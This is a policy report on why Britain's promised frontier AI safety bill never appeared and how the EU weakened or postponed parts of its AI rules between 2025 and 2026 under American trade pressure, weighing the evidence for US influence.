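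The bill was meant to turn the voluntary testing agreement of November 2023 into a legal duty for developers of the largest models to submit them to AISI. Kyle told a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024, the day after Trump's election, that the voluntary agreement was working but that he would make it binding. He would also make the institute an arm's-length body, able to act independently of ministers, according to the newspaper's report in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. Later that month a minister told the House of Lords that the bill would put the institute "on a statutory footing". Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), also shows that the government wanted existing regulators to deal with the use of AI in particular industries.

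This plan was much smaller than the EU's AI Act. Kyle assured technology companies that he would not produce a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one to which everyone adds an extra measure, the trade magazine Computing reported. In December 2024 he told MPs that developers would face no stricter safety-testing conditions than under the voluntary framework, according to *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024). The government never published a draft, so it is unclear whether AISI could have stopped the release of a model that failed its tests, or what penalty a company would have faced for refusing to take part.

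Even a modest law would have prevented ministers from changing the institute's legal functions with a press release and developers from ending their cooperation whenever they liked. Developers' freedom to stop cooperating became important in 2026, when the Trump administration asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release. The administration had reversed that request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Under a British legal duty, companies would have had to weigh American pressure against the law of a country where they did business.

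### The delay of February 2025

Ministers were still promising the bill two weeks after Trump took office. In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 3rd February 2025* (2025), the government said it would meet its manifesto commitment with "highly targeted legislation" and strengthen AISI.

On 24 February the Guardian published a different account. Unnamed Labour figures told it that the bill, which ministers had first hoped to publish before Christmas 2024, would not appear before the summer. They said ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration, and one described a reluctance to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The sources may well have known what ministers were thinking, but readers cannot tell how close they were to the decision or whether they had reasons to criticise it.

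The government did not confirm this explanation. A spokesperson for Kyle's department replied that it still intended to legislate, was refining proposals to "incentivise innovation and investment", and would start a public consultation "in due course" (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). The spokesperson did not directly deny that American views had affected the timetable, and the reply fits almost any reason for delay.

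Onwurah was also suspicious, and said her committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the absence of a bill was a response to criticism of European AI policy by Vance and Elon Musk. Her concern is notable because she belonged to the governing party and regularly questioned its ministers, but she did not claim to know the motive. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes the delay as one of several moves to align Britain with Washington and avoid tariffs. It draws on the press coverage, so it adds little independent support to the Guardian's report.

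### From a wider bill to no bill

By June 2025 Kyle was planning a broader law that would cover copyright as well as safety, and he no longer expected to introduce it before the next parliamentary session. AI companies train their models on books, songs and pictures, and many British writers and musicians wanted the companies to ask permission and pay. The government had proposed to allow training unless the owner of a work objected.

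The dispute had already held up another law. Members of the House of Lords repeatedly tried to add protections for artists to a data bill, and the two houses sent it back and forth until it passed on 19 June. The final law contained very little on AI and copyright, but it required ministers to publish a report and an economic assessment within nine months, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* explains. By tying safety testing to the copyright dispute, Kyle had accepted something close to the Christmas tree bill he had promised to avoid.

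Starmer moved Kyle to another post in September 2025 and replaced him with Liz Kendall. On 3 December she told Onwurah's committee that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the parliamentary session due to start in mid-2026. Hersey (2025) reported in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* that she preferred laws on specific problems, such as protecting children online. She named economic growth as her first priority, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025). She also said that the Online Safety Act did not cover every AI chatbot and that she would legislate to close the gap if necessary.

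Two weeks later one of her junior ministers, Kanishka Narayan, answered a question about regulation by saying that "AI is already regulated in the UK". His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), mentions the laws on data protection, competition and equality. These laws limit how companies and public bodies use AI, but they do not require a developer to find out whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, the kind of risk the promised bill was meant to address.

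The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. The main proposal affecting AI was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let departments revise or repeal rules they considered outdated or burdensome (Bacudo, 2026, *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes*). The bill would also let companies test AI tools with fewer safeguards under controlled conditions (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*). The government had separately done some work on compulsory pre-release testing, but this lapsed in Starmer's last months. When members of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation on 16 July, a minister pointed to the growth bill and AISI (Westminster Brief, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Andy Burnham replaced Starmer within days, and ministers did not seek new powers over frontier AI until October.

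### The Technology Prosperity Deal

While the AI bill was delayed, Britain negotiated with Washington over technology and trade. The two governments signed the US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covered AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear power. *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (Fattahi, 2025) puts the associated investment at £31 billion. Most of the money was to come from American companies, including £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google, according to TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold*.

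The governments also agreed that AISI would work with its American counterpart, which the Trump administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two bodies would exchange staff and improve methods of measuring what advanced models can do. Washington evidently did not object to a British institute testing American models by agreement.

The deal was not binding. It accompanied the Economic Prosperity Deal, a broader trade agreement of May 2025, according to AJ Bell's *US suspends implementation of UK tech cooperation deal*. This link let the United States use the technology deal in other disputes. On 15 December British officials confirmed that the United States had suspended the technology deal the week before, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Michael West Media's *US suspends technology deal with Britain* (2025). When Michael Kratsios, the White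 House science adviser, spoke of resuming cooperation, he referred to the section that tied the deal to progress on the May agreement, according to China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025).

The Financial Times emphasised American complaints about British rules on food and industrial goods. The New York Times named online safety rules, the digital services tax and restrictions on food, according to ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*. Food was probably a major part of the dispute, since both newspapers mentioned it. The United States had long wanted Britain to recognise American food standards.

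The digital complaints concerned rules already in force. Britain has charged its digital services tax since April 2020, and TechRepublic reports that it raises about £800 million a year. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had been able to enforce the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content since March 2025, according to the news site TechInformed.

None of these accounts mentions AISI or the AI bill among the American grievances. Before the United States suspended the deal, Kendall had already told MPs that she did not expect a bill, so the suspension cannot have caused her decision. It may have discouraged ministers from changing their minds before the King's Speech in May. Washington had put cooperation on AI at risk over beef and taxes, and a new law aimed at American AI developers could have given it another reason to do so. The British government responded cautiously in public,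 saying that it was focused on resuming talks promptly, Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reported.

### Why there was no bill

The best evidence that fear of the American reaction delayed the bill comes from February 2025, when people inside the governing party gave it as a reason. But the bill was already late by then. Kyle had also repeated his promise the day after Trump won the election, which suggests that the result did not immediately change the plan, although the government may have repeated its position in public while ministers reconsidered it in private. On this evidence, American influence probably contributed to the first delay, but it is not clear that the bill would have appeared on time without it.

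Ministers were willing to annoy Washington over other digital rules. They kept the digital services tax through 2025, and Kendall offered to extend the Online Safety Act to more chatbots at about the time the Americans were complaining about the act. In July 2026 she counted a ban on social media services for children under 16 among her proudest achievements, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Most of the companies affected were American. Public demand may explain part of the difference, since parents had asked loudly for the ban while few voters were asking for tests of unreleased AI models. But the comparison has limits, because a ban for British children does not affect an American company's worldwide launch of a new model, and Trump cared a great deal about American leadership in AI.

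The government's wish for investment is hard to separate from its fear of Washington, since most of the likely investors were American, but the wish for investment came first. Starmer published an AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, and Jackson notes that it made little mention of safety. A government with that policy might have postponed the bill under any American president. Yet Kyle had promised that the legal duties would be no stricter than the voluntary ones, so compliance should have cost companies little. Companies had more reason to worry that Parliament might add stricter duties, or that a later government might use the new powers more aggressively.

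The copyright dispute explains only part of the bill's delay. Once Kyle had combined copyright with AI safety, ministers had good reason to wait for the report due in March 2026. But the bill had already been delayed when the government still planned a short bill on safety alone. The dispute also did not stop ministers from separating the two subjects again. In March the government retreated from its copyright plans and paused, but two months later it still left frontier AI out of the King's Speech.

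Political turmoil is a plausible reason for the loss of momentum in 2026. In May, Jones said Starmer faced his "sternest political test", and a prime minister fighting for his job had little time for a technical bill that could cause trouble with Washington. Burnham then divided responsibility for technology among several parts of government (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). He abolished the technology department, and in September some of its former teams had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). But this reorganisation came more than seven months after Kendall had all but ruled out the bill.

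After leaving office, Kendall (2026) argued in *Prepare or decline* that Britain cannot deal with the most serious risks through its own legislation alone, because the most powerful models are in the United States and China. She still wanted independent checks on companies' safety claims and thought Britain should pursue them with its allies. Her argument is weaker against the bill Labour had promised, because Britain could make testing a condition of offering a model to British users. A developer might respond by releasing the model elsewhere first, and Britain, with about 70 million people, has less power to discourage that than the much larger EU.

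## American objections to the EU AI Act, 2025 to mid-2026

The EU had already passed the kind of binding law that Britain kept postponing, so the United States could only ask it to weaken, delay or abandon its rules. Between February 2025 and July 2026 the EU dropped a proposed law on liability for harm from AI and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Many European companies and governments also wanted that postponement. The Trump administration had reportedly asked the EU to suspend the whole Act, but the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, stayed on their original timetable.

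### The AI liability directive

The AI Act aims to prevent harm but gives no right to compensation to people harmed by an AI system. The European Commission proposed the AI liability directive in September 2022 to make it easier for such people to sue. Under most national laws, a claimant must prove the defendant's fault, the damage and a causal link between the two. The causal link is hard to prove with AI because outsiders cannot see how a system reached its result and the developer may treat the details as trade secrets.

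The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes the proposal's two main remedies. National courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and could have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise. For example, a job applicant automatically rejected by hiring software could have obtained the software's technical records and shown that its developer had neglected the AI Act's data requirements. The developer would then have had to prove that this neglect had not affected the result.

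The directive would have filled a gap in the EU's revised product liability law, which now treats software as a product. That law covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, as the legal scholar Cristina Frattone explains in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). She thought the proposal valuable but weak. It did not define fault, its thresholds were vague, and it appeared to exclude cases where a person made the final decision after reading an AI system's recommendation. It would not have required anyone to test a model, although the risk of paying damages might have made developers more careful.

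On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the directive among the proposals it planned to withdraw. The Commission's stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement", according to the IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance. It formally withdrew the proposal in October.

The timing made people suspect American influence. *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) reported that the Commission had added the directive to the list only in the final version of the programme. But Vance had not mentioned liability in his speech, and none of the accounts of the withdrawal describes an American request for it. Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, told the Financial Times that week that the EU was cutting regulation to become more competitive and that this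 was not "dependent on the US", according to *Europe relaxes AI regulation in bid to keep up with US* (2025). She had an obvious reason to say so, since saying that the EU had given in to Washington would have invited more demands.

The proposal's history supports her, however. According to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, EU governments had shown little interest in it since 2022, and diplomats had been openly indifferent. A Commission official told members of the European Parliament that the proposal was withdrawn mainly because the file was difficult. Three party groups on the Parliament's internal market committee also rejected the proposal, and the committee later called it premature and unnecessary. Poland, which chaired the meetings of EU governments in the first half of 2025, still wanted to continue work on it.

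Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped*, reported that Virkkunen pushed strongly for the withdrawal inside the Commission, while Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was not very invested in defending it. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through the Parliament, blamed industry lobbyists and told the IAPP that the Commission had "caved" to large technology companies. Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, attributed the withdrawal mainly to a lack of supporters. Frattone also thought that American opposition might have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects had been poor before the summit. Washington may have affected the timing of the withdrawal, but the directive would probably have failed anyway.

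### The letter against the code of practice

In April 2025, the administration made a much more specific request, about the code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Act sets the duties for these models only in broad terms, and the code was to provide the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows the code has an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act, while other developers must find their own way to show this.

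In September 2024 the Commission asked 13 experts, including Bengio, to draft the code. About 1,000 companies, campaign groups and other interested parties commented on their drafts. Large American companies complained throughout that the drafters were adding duties not in the Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, said in February 2025 that the company would not sign the version then under discussion.

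The Commission and the drafters had begun to respond to these complaints before the American government wrote to them. Virkkunen said in February that the code would not require more reporting than the existing rules. In March the drafters removed "large-scale discrimination" from the list of risks that companies would have to manage, over the objections of several members of the European Parliament. Fortune (2025) reported that some lawmakers who had helped write the AI Act were by then worried that the EU would weaken the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration.

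The US Mission to the EU sent its letter to the Commission and several European governments, Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported on 25 April in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. In the letter, the mission said the EU should not adopt the code in its current form. It complained that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" and asked for changes "to better enable AI innovation", according to Haeck (2025) in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*.

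Bloomberg reported a more ambitious demand, citing one person familiar with the letter. According to that person, the letter called the code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause all implementation of the AI Act until it had dealt with the American objections. The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) reproduces this account. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter, but the only source for the reported request to suspend the Act is that unnamed person.

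The complaint about added duties had some merit. Haeck describes the code as a patch for questions legislators failed to settle when they negotiated the Act. The Commission had warned that life could be more complicated for companies that did not sign, so a voluntary code could in practice impose duties that no elected body had approved. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for large technology companies, said the drafters had spent months on matters outside the Act, including a proposal that EU legislators had explicitly rejected. But the Act required the Commission to have a code written because the Act's text was too general to follow. A duty to assess systemic risks, for example, has little effect until someone specifies which risks to assess and how.

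Haeck noticed that many of the mission's arguments repeated those of American companies, which makes it hard to separate the government's influence from theirs. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code. The groups said the companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" in the drafting. The Commission replied that all participants had had the same opportunities, and CCIA Europe pointed out that model developers made up only 5 percent of participants. That percentage is a poor measure of their influence, because the Commission needed the developers' signatures.

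### Publication of the code

The Commission missed the code's legal deadline of 2 May 2025, a week after the letter became public. In *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, Kroet (2025) reported that an official in the Commission's AI Office said participants had asked for longer consultations. The official had noticed no change in American companies' attitude since Trump took office and called them "very proactive". At the end of April, Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported that publication might be late but the Commission intended to go ahead.

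The experts delivered the final code on 10 July, ten weeks late, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. They must write a safety framework and consider four dangers in particular: large cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The drafters kept the subjects that were central at Bletchley and that Vance left out of his Paris speech.

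Most leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

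These signatures weaken the American government's claim that the code was too burdensome, at least in its final form. Companies that expected it to ruin their business in Europe would probably not have signed. But the Act's duties would apply to them whether or not they signed, and the Commission had promised signatories more trust and less paperwork. Several had also published their own safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, so parts of the safety chapter required little new work from them.

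The letter may have led the drafters to soften some passages between April and July, although no official has said so. The code still went ahead with its safety chapter included.

### The refusal to stop the clock

A wider campaign to delay the AI Act peaked just before the code appeared. In June 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the main duties by two years. Many of these companies did not sell AI models but were worried about using AI in their own products and factories while the rules remained unclear.

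Commentators wondered whether this was a "Washington effect", in which European leaders feared that strict rules would leave their economies behind a less regulated United States. CEPA, an American think tank on European security and policy, raised the question but also noted that the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to strip Trump's budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Congress thus declined to impose the administration's policy of light regulation on the states.

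On 4 July Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, ruled out delaying or pausing the Act or granting a grace period. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August as planned. The Commission would be able to enforce them against new models from August 2026 and against models already on the market from August 2027. Requests to put the whole Act on hold had so far failed, including one from the American government if Bloomberg's source was right.

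### The Digital Omnibus

Four months later the Commission proposed to postpone part of the Act after all. On 7 November the Financial Times described a draft that would give companies already using high-risk systems a one-year grace period and postpone fines for some transparency violations until August 2027. A senior EU official told the newspaper that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible adjustments to the AI Act and other digital laws (Nolan, 2025, *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*). Regnier replied that the Commission remained fully behind the Act and had not yet decided anything. Ten days later Virkkunen said she planned "targeted amendments" (Euronews, 2025, *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*).

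The Commission published its proposal on 19 November as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also included changes to data protection law. It wanted the high-risk duties to start once technical standards were ready, with a final date in case they were not. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates and agreed on them fairly easily.

The Parliament and the member states' negotiators argued for longer over AI built into products such as machines, medical devices and toys, which must already meet the EU's product safety laws. The Parliament wanted to exempt many of these products from the AI Act's main requirements and regulate them mostly under those older laws. The member states' negotiators resisted, and talks collapsed on the night of 28 April 2026 after about 12 hours, as Carrier Management (2026) and the IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline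 looms* reported.

The two sides reached a compromise in May. Machinery containing AI would have to meet only the machinery rules, and the Commission would add equivalent health and safety safeguards to those rules, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). Medical devices and toys stayed within the Act. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems.

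| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amendment temporarily reduced protection. Until December 2027, companies can sell new software for sorting job applications without first passing the Act's conformity assessment, though other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection, still apply. The amendment also gave developers more time to add watermarks to AI-generated material, according to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, and extended some of the relief for small firms to slightly larger ones.

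The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to enforce them was still due to begin in August 2026. The amendment strengthened central supervision in one respect. If a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office now supervises both, with some exceptions. American developers may find one regulator in Brussels more convenient than many national ones, but they lose the chance of being supervised by a more lenient national authority.

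The legislators rejected one of the Commission's proposals for loosening the Act, which would have let companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, more freely to find and correct bias in AI systems. The final text kept the existing requirement that such use be strictly necessary.

European legislators also added a ban to the Act on AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, known as "nudification" apps, and for making child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Support for a ban had grown after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of such images around the start of 2026. Legislators were evidently willing to add a rule that affected an American company while postponing other rules.

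### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The official's remark to the Financial Times is the best evidence that American pressure contributed to the Omnibus, because it came from someone inside an EU institution and described direct contact on changes to the AI Act. But the official did not say what the Americans had asked for or that the Commission had changed anything as a result. By then Trump had also threatened tariffs over the EU's rules for online platforms, so the Commission had a reason to look cooperative on technology. The Jerusalem Post's *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act*, another summary of the Financial Times report, mentions months of urging by Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, as well as the administration's pressure.

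The delay in technical standards probably justified some postponement. The AI Act requires suitable data and human oversight, but companies need to know how much testing or oversight is adequate. European standards bodies were supposed to answer such questions in 2025, and a company that followed their standards could presume that it was complying, but the work fell far behind. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Without a delay, companies would have had to comply in August with requirements that nobody had fully explained. This problem had nothing to do with Washington, and it affected general-purpose models differently because their code of practice was finished.

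Late standards were a reason to postpone the requirements for machinery, but the amendment also moved machinery out of those requirements and gave medium-sized firms exemptions. Those changes came from a broader campaign to make Europe more competitive. As Csernatoni recounts, Draghi's 2024 report found that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European and that only 11 percent of EU firms used AI. AI companies in the EU had attracted $8 billion of venture capital in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States. She argues that the shortage of capital and the fragmented European market explain this gap better than regulation does, but Draghi's explanation had more influence in Brussels. In September 2025 he called on the EU to pause the high-risk stage of the AI Act until it better understood the drawbacks.

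The German company Siemens, which makes industrial machinery and software, told Politico that the reform had to end "double regulation". The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, supported looser rules for industrial AI, the IAPP reported. Critics in Germany called the EU's rules a "corset" on industry, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. But the day before the April talks, the Social Democrats in the German parliament, who were part of Merz's government, warned their colleagues in Brussels that the proposed changes would leave gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones.

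The final amendment fits the European explanation better. The machinery exemption was a German priority, and the amendment did not change the duties for general-purpose models, which were the subject of the American letter. If the Commission had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington, it would have had good reason to change those duties first. American companies gained from the postponement because they sell many of the high-risk systems used in Europe, but their European competitors and customers also gained.

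Critics said the agreement showed Europe "caving in to Big Tech", according to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The report attributed the Commission's simplification drive to business complaints about overlapping rules and red tape. US pressure probably made the Commission more willing to change the Act and may have affected how quickly it did so. The size of that effect is unknown, and some delay to the high-risk duties was likely even without US pressure.

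### The evidence for the American complaint

The Trump administration treated the AI Act as a trade barrier. The US Trade Representative included it in both the 2025 and 2026 editions of its annual list of foreign measures that it considers obstacles to American exports (St. Louis 2026, *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*). St. Louis works for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the administration's trade policy, and she thinks these lists repeat the demands of large companies.

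Nagrath makes the most detailed case that the Act burdens American firms in particular. She cites both general-purpose models, most of which are American, and high-risk systems. Palantir supplies software to police forces in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and an industry report listed 20 important suppliers of AI to European health care, 65 percent of them headquartered in the United States.

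She also argues that the Act helps China. Chinese chatbots receive about 0.03 percent of European chatbot traffic, so their developers pay little to comply with European law and can spend the money on research or on markets in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia. Large fines would leave American companies with less to invest as the gap between American and Chinese models is narrowing.

Her figures show that American companies bear most of the burden, but not that the EU discriminates against them. A Chinese developer with the same share of the European market would face the same duties. The American companies pay more because they sell more in Europe, where they also earn more. An unequal burden can still be a legitimate complaint if the rules are badly designed, but that complaint would apply whichever country's companies were affected.

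Nagrath's argument also depends on how much compliance costs, but the only figures she gives are the maximum fines. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group sceptical of regulation, wrote in comments to the Trade Representative that the AI Act and several other EU laws each impose, or are likely to impose, direct costs of more than $100 million a year on major American technology companies. That would be a serious expense for a start-up, but it is about 0.04 percent of Microsoft's annual revenue, even if Microsoft paid the whole $100 million itself. The indirect costs, such as products that companies delay or never offer in Europe, could be much larger.

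John Lidiard and others at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, tried to measure those delays in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026. They collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and checked whether each model came out in the EU and Britain at the same time as in the United States. Where one did not, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

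Lidiard and his colleagues found that the companies had delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain. The 68 cases appear to count the EU and Britain separately. They tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 cases and something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, in nine. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in Britain. Models that handled images, sound or live video were delayed or withheld more often than text-only models.

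The study supports the general American claim that European regulation can keep new AI products off the market, but it gives much less support to the complaint about the AI Act. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on using personal data to train models, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. The GDPR was one of the two laws Vance had criticised by name in Paris, so the findings fit his speech better than they fit the letter about the code of practice.

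Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet companies delayed more models in the EU. GovAI attributed the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators there taking longer to explain how the law applied to language models. If that is right, clearer guidance could prevent many of the delays without weakening data protection. The Commission's separate proposal to ease data rules for AI developers was still before the European Parliament in July 2026, according to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute 2026).

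GovAI's percentages give every release equal weight, so a minor research model counts as much as a company's best product. Britain never had to wait for the model ranked highest in general capability at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could build applications with the model from the start. The reasons for delays are also uncertain, because companies often explain them publicly only when it suits them, and a company lobbying against a law has an incentive to blame it. The sample contains only four companies, all American.

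Figueiredo (2026) stressed in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the finding about the AI Act could change. The duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the eight years studied, and the Commission could not yet impose fines for breaking them. But the early signs did not support the American prediction that the Act would drive models away. Delays had become less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or Britain.

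The following table sets what the Americans asked for, or complained about, against what the EU did by the end of July 2026.

| American request or complaint | Result in the EU | Evidence of American influence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid "excessive regulation" of AI (Vance, February 2025) | The Commission withdrew the proposed liability directive the same day | Timing only; Vance did not mention it, and governments had shown little interest in it |
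| Do not adopt the code of practice in its current form (letter, April 2025) | The Commission published the code ten weeks late, with its safety chapter; most leading American developers signed | Possible effect on the wording, but no official has confirmed one |
| Suspend the whole AI Act until the EU has dealt with American objections (letter, according to one unnamed source) | The Commission refused a pause in July 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models applied from August | None at that stage |
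| Unspecified adjustments to the AI Act (talks reported in November 2025) | The EU postponed high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months, left those for general-purpose models in place and added a ban on nudification apps | An unnamed EU official confirmed talks; late standards and European industry were probably enough to cause a delay |
| The AI Act is a trade barrier (US trade reports, 2025 and 2026) | The Act stayed in force, with fines still based on worldwide turnover | None on the fines |

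## Tariff threats and visa bans over EU digital rules, 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration disliked several European digital laws, including the AI Act, but used most of its leverage against the others. From February 2025 it threatened the EU with tariffs, restrictions on European companies and visa bans, mainly over digital services taxes, the DSA and the DMA. By early December 2026 it had banned five Europeans from the United States and refused to lower its steel tariffs, but it had not imposed a new tariff over a digital law. The EU continued to enforce the DSA and DMA.

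### The memorandum of February 2025

Ten days after Vance's speech in Paris, Trump set out his policy in the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), addressed to his trade and finance officials. He said his administration would respond with tariffs and other measures if a foreign government imposed a tax, fine or rule that was discriminatory, disproportionate or designed to transfer money from American companies. He accused foreign governments of designing digital services taxes to "plunder American companies".

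The instructions in President Trump's memorandum were mostly about taxes and online content. He told the US Trade Representative to decide whether to renew the Section 301 investigations from his first term into the digital services taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain. He also ordered officials to investigate whether any EU country or Britain was pushing American companies to moderate content in ways that undermined free speech, which was how the administration saw the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. In a fact sheet published with the memorandum, the White House said the Digital Services Act and the EU's Digital Markets Act would face scrutiny.

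Trump told officials to consider foreign regulations that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation of United States companies". He did not mention AI, but this wording could cover the AI Act, along with almost any other law that costs an American company money. Officials were therefore allowed, though not instructed, to complain about the AI Act.

### The Turnberry deal

Trump threatened a 30 percent tariff on EU goods from 1 August 2025. On 27 July, he and von der Leyen agreed on the outline of a trade deal in Turnberry, Scotland. The EU would abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods, and the United States would charge 15 percent on most European goods but keep its 50 percent tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025).

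The two sides then published separate accounts that differed on what they had agreed (The Brussels Times, *EU*). Their common text, the *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (European Commission, 2025), was not ready until 21 August and is not legally binding (German Marshall Fund, 2025).

Digital rules come up in the seventeenth of its 19 points, where the two sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which telecoms operators wanted to charge companies such as Netflix and Google for the traffic they send. Both sides promised not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software.

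The United States and the EU did not define "unjustified". American officials could therefore call the Digital Markets Act (DMA) an unjustified barrier that the EU had promised to address, and European officials could reply that the law was justified because it applied the same criteria to every company. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said the EU had kept its digital rules out of the negotiations.

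The rest of the text supports his account. The negotiators named the laws that the EU agreed to adjust, which were its deforestation law, its carbon charge on imports and two directives on corporate sustainability. For one of these, they specified the clauses that the EU would propose to change. They did not name the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act. The American negotiators surely wanted to include at least the first two, so the vague wording was probably as much as they could get.

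On AI, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to prevent the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". Vance had asked allies for much the same in Paris, and the EU could do both without changing any safety rule.

*All the trade promises the EU and the US never meant to keep*, Politico's review of the deal after a year (Gijs, Munster and colleagues, 2026), lists easing "green and tech regulations" among the promises made at Turnberry. That is accurate for the environmental laws but too broad for technology, where the EU had promised only to forgo network fees and customs duties and to keep talking.

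### From Trump's August threat to Lutnick's offer

On 25 August 2025, four days after the joint statement, Trump wrote on social media that digital taxes and regulations of digital services and markets were "all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology" (quoted in Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), 2026). He threatened any country that did not remove such measures with "substantial" extra tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. He did not name the EU, but his wording closely followed the titles of the DSA and DMA. A Commission spokeswoman replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its own territory.

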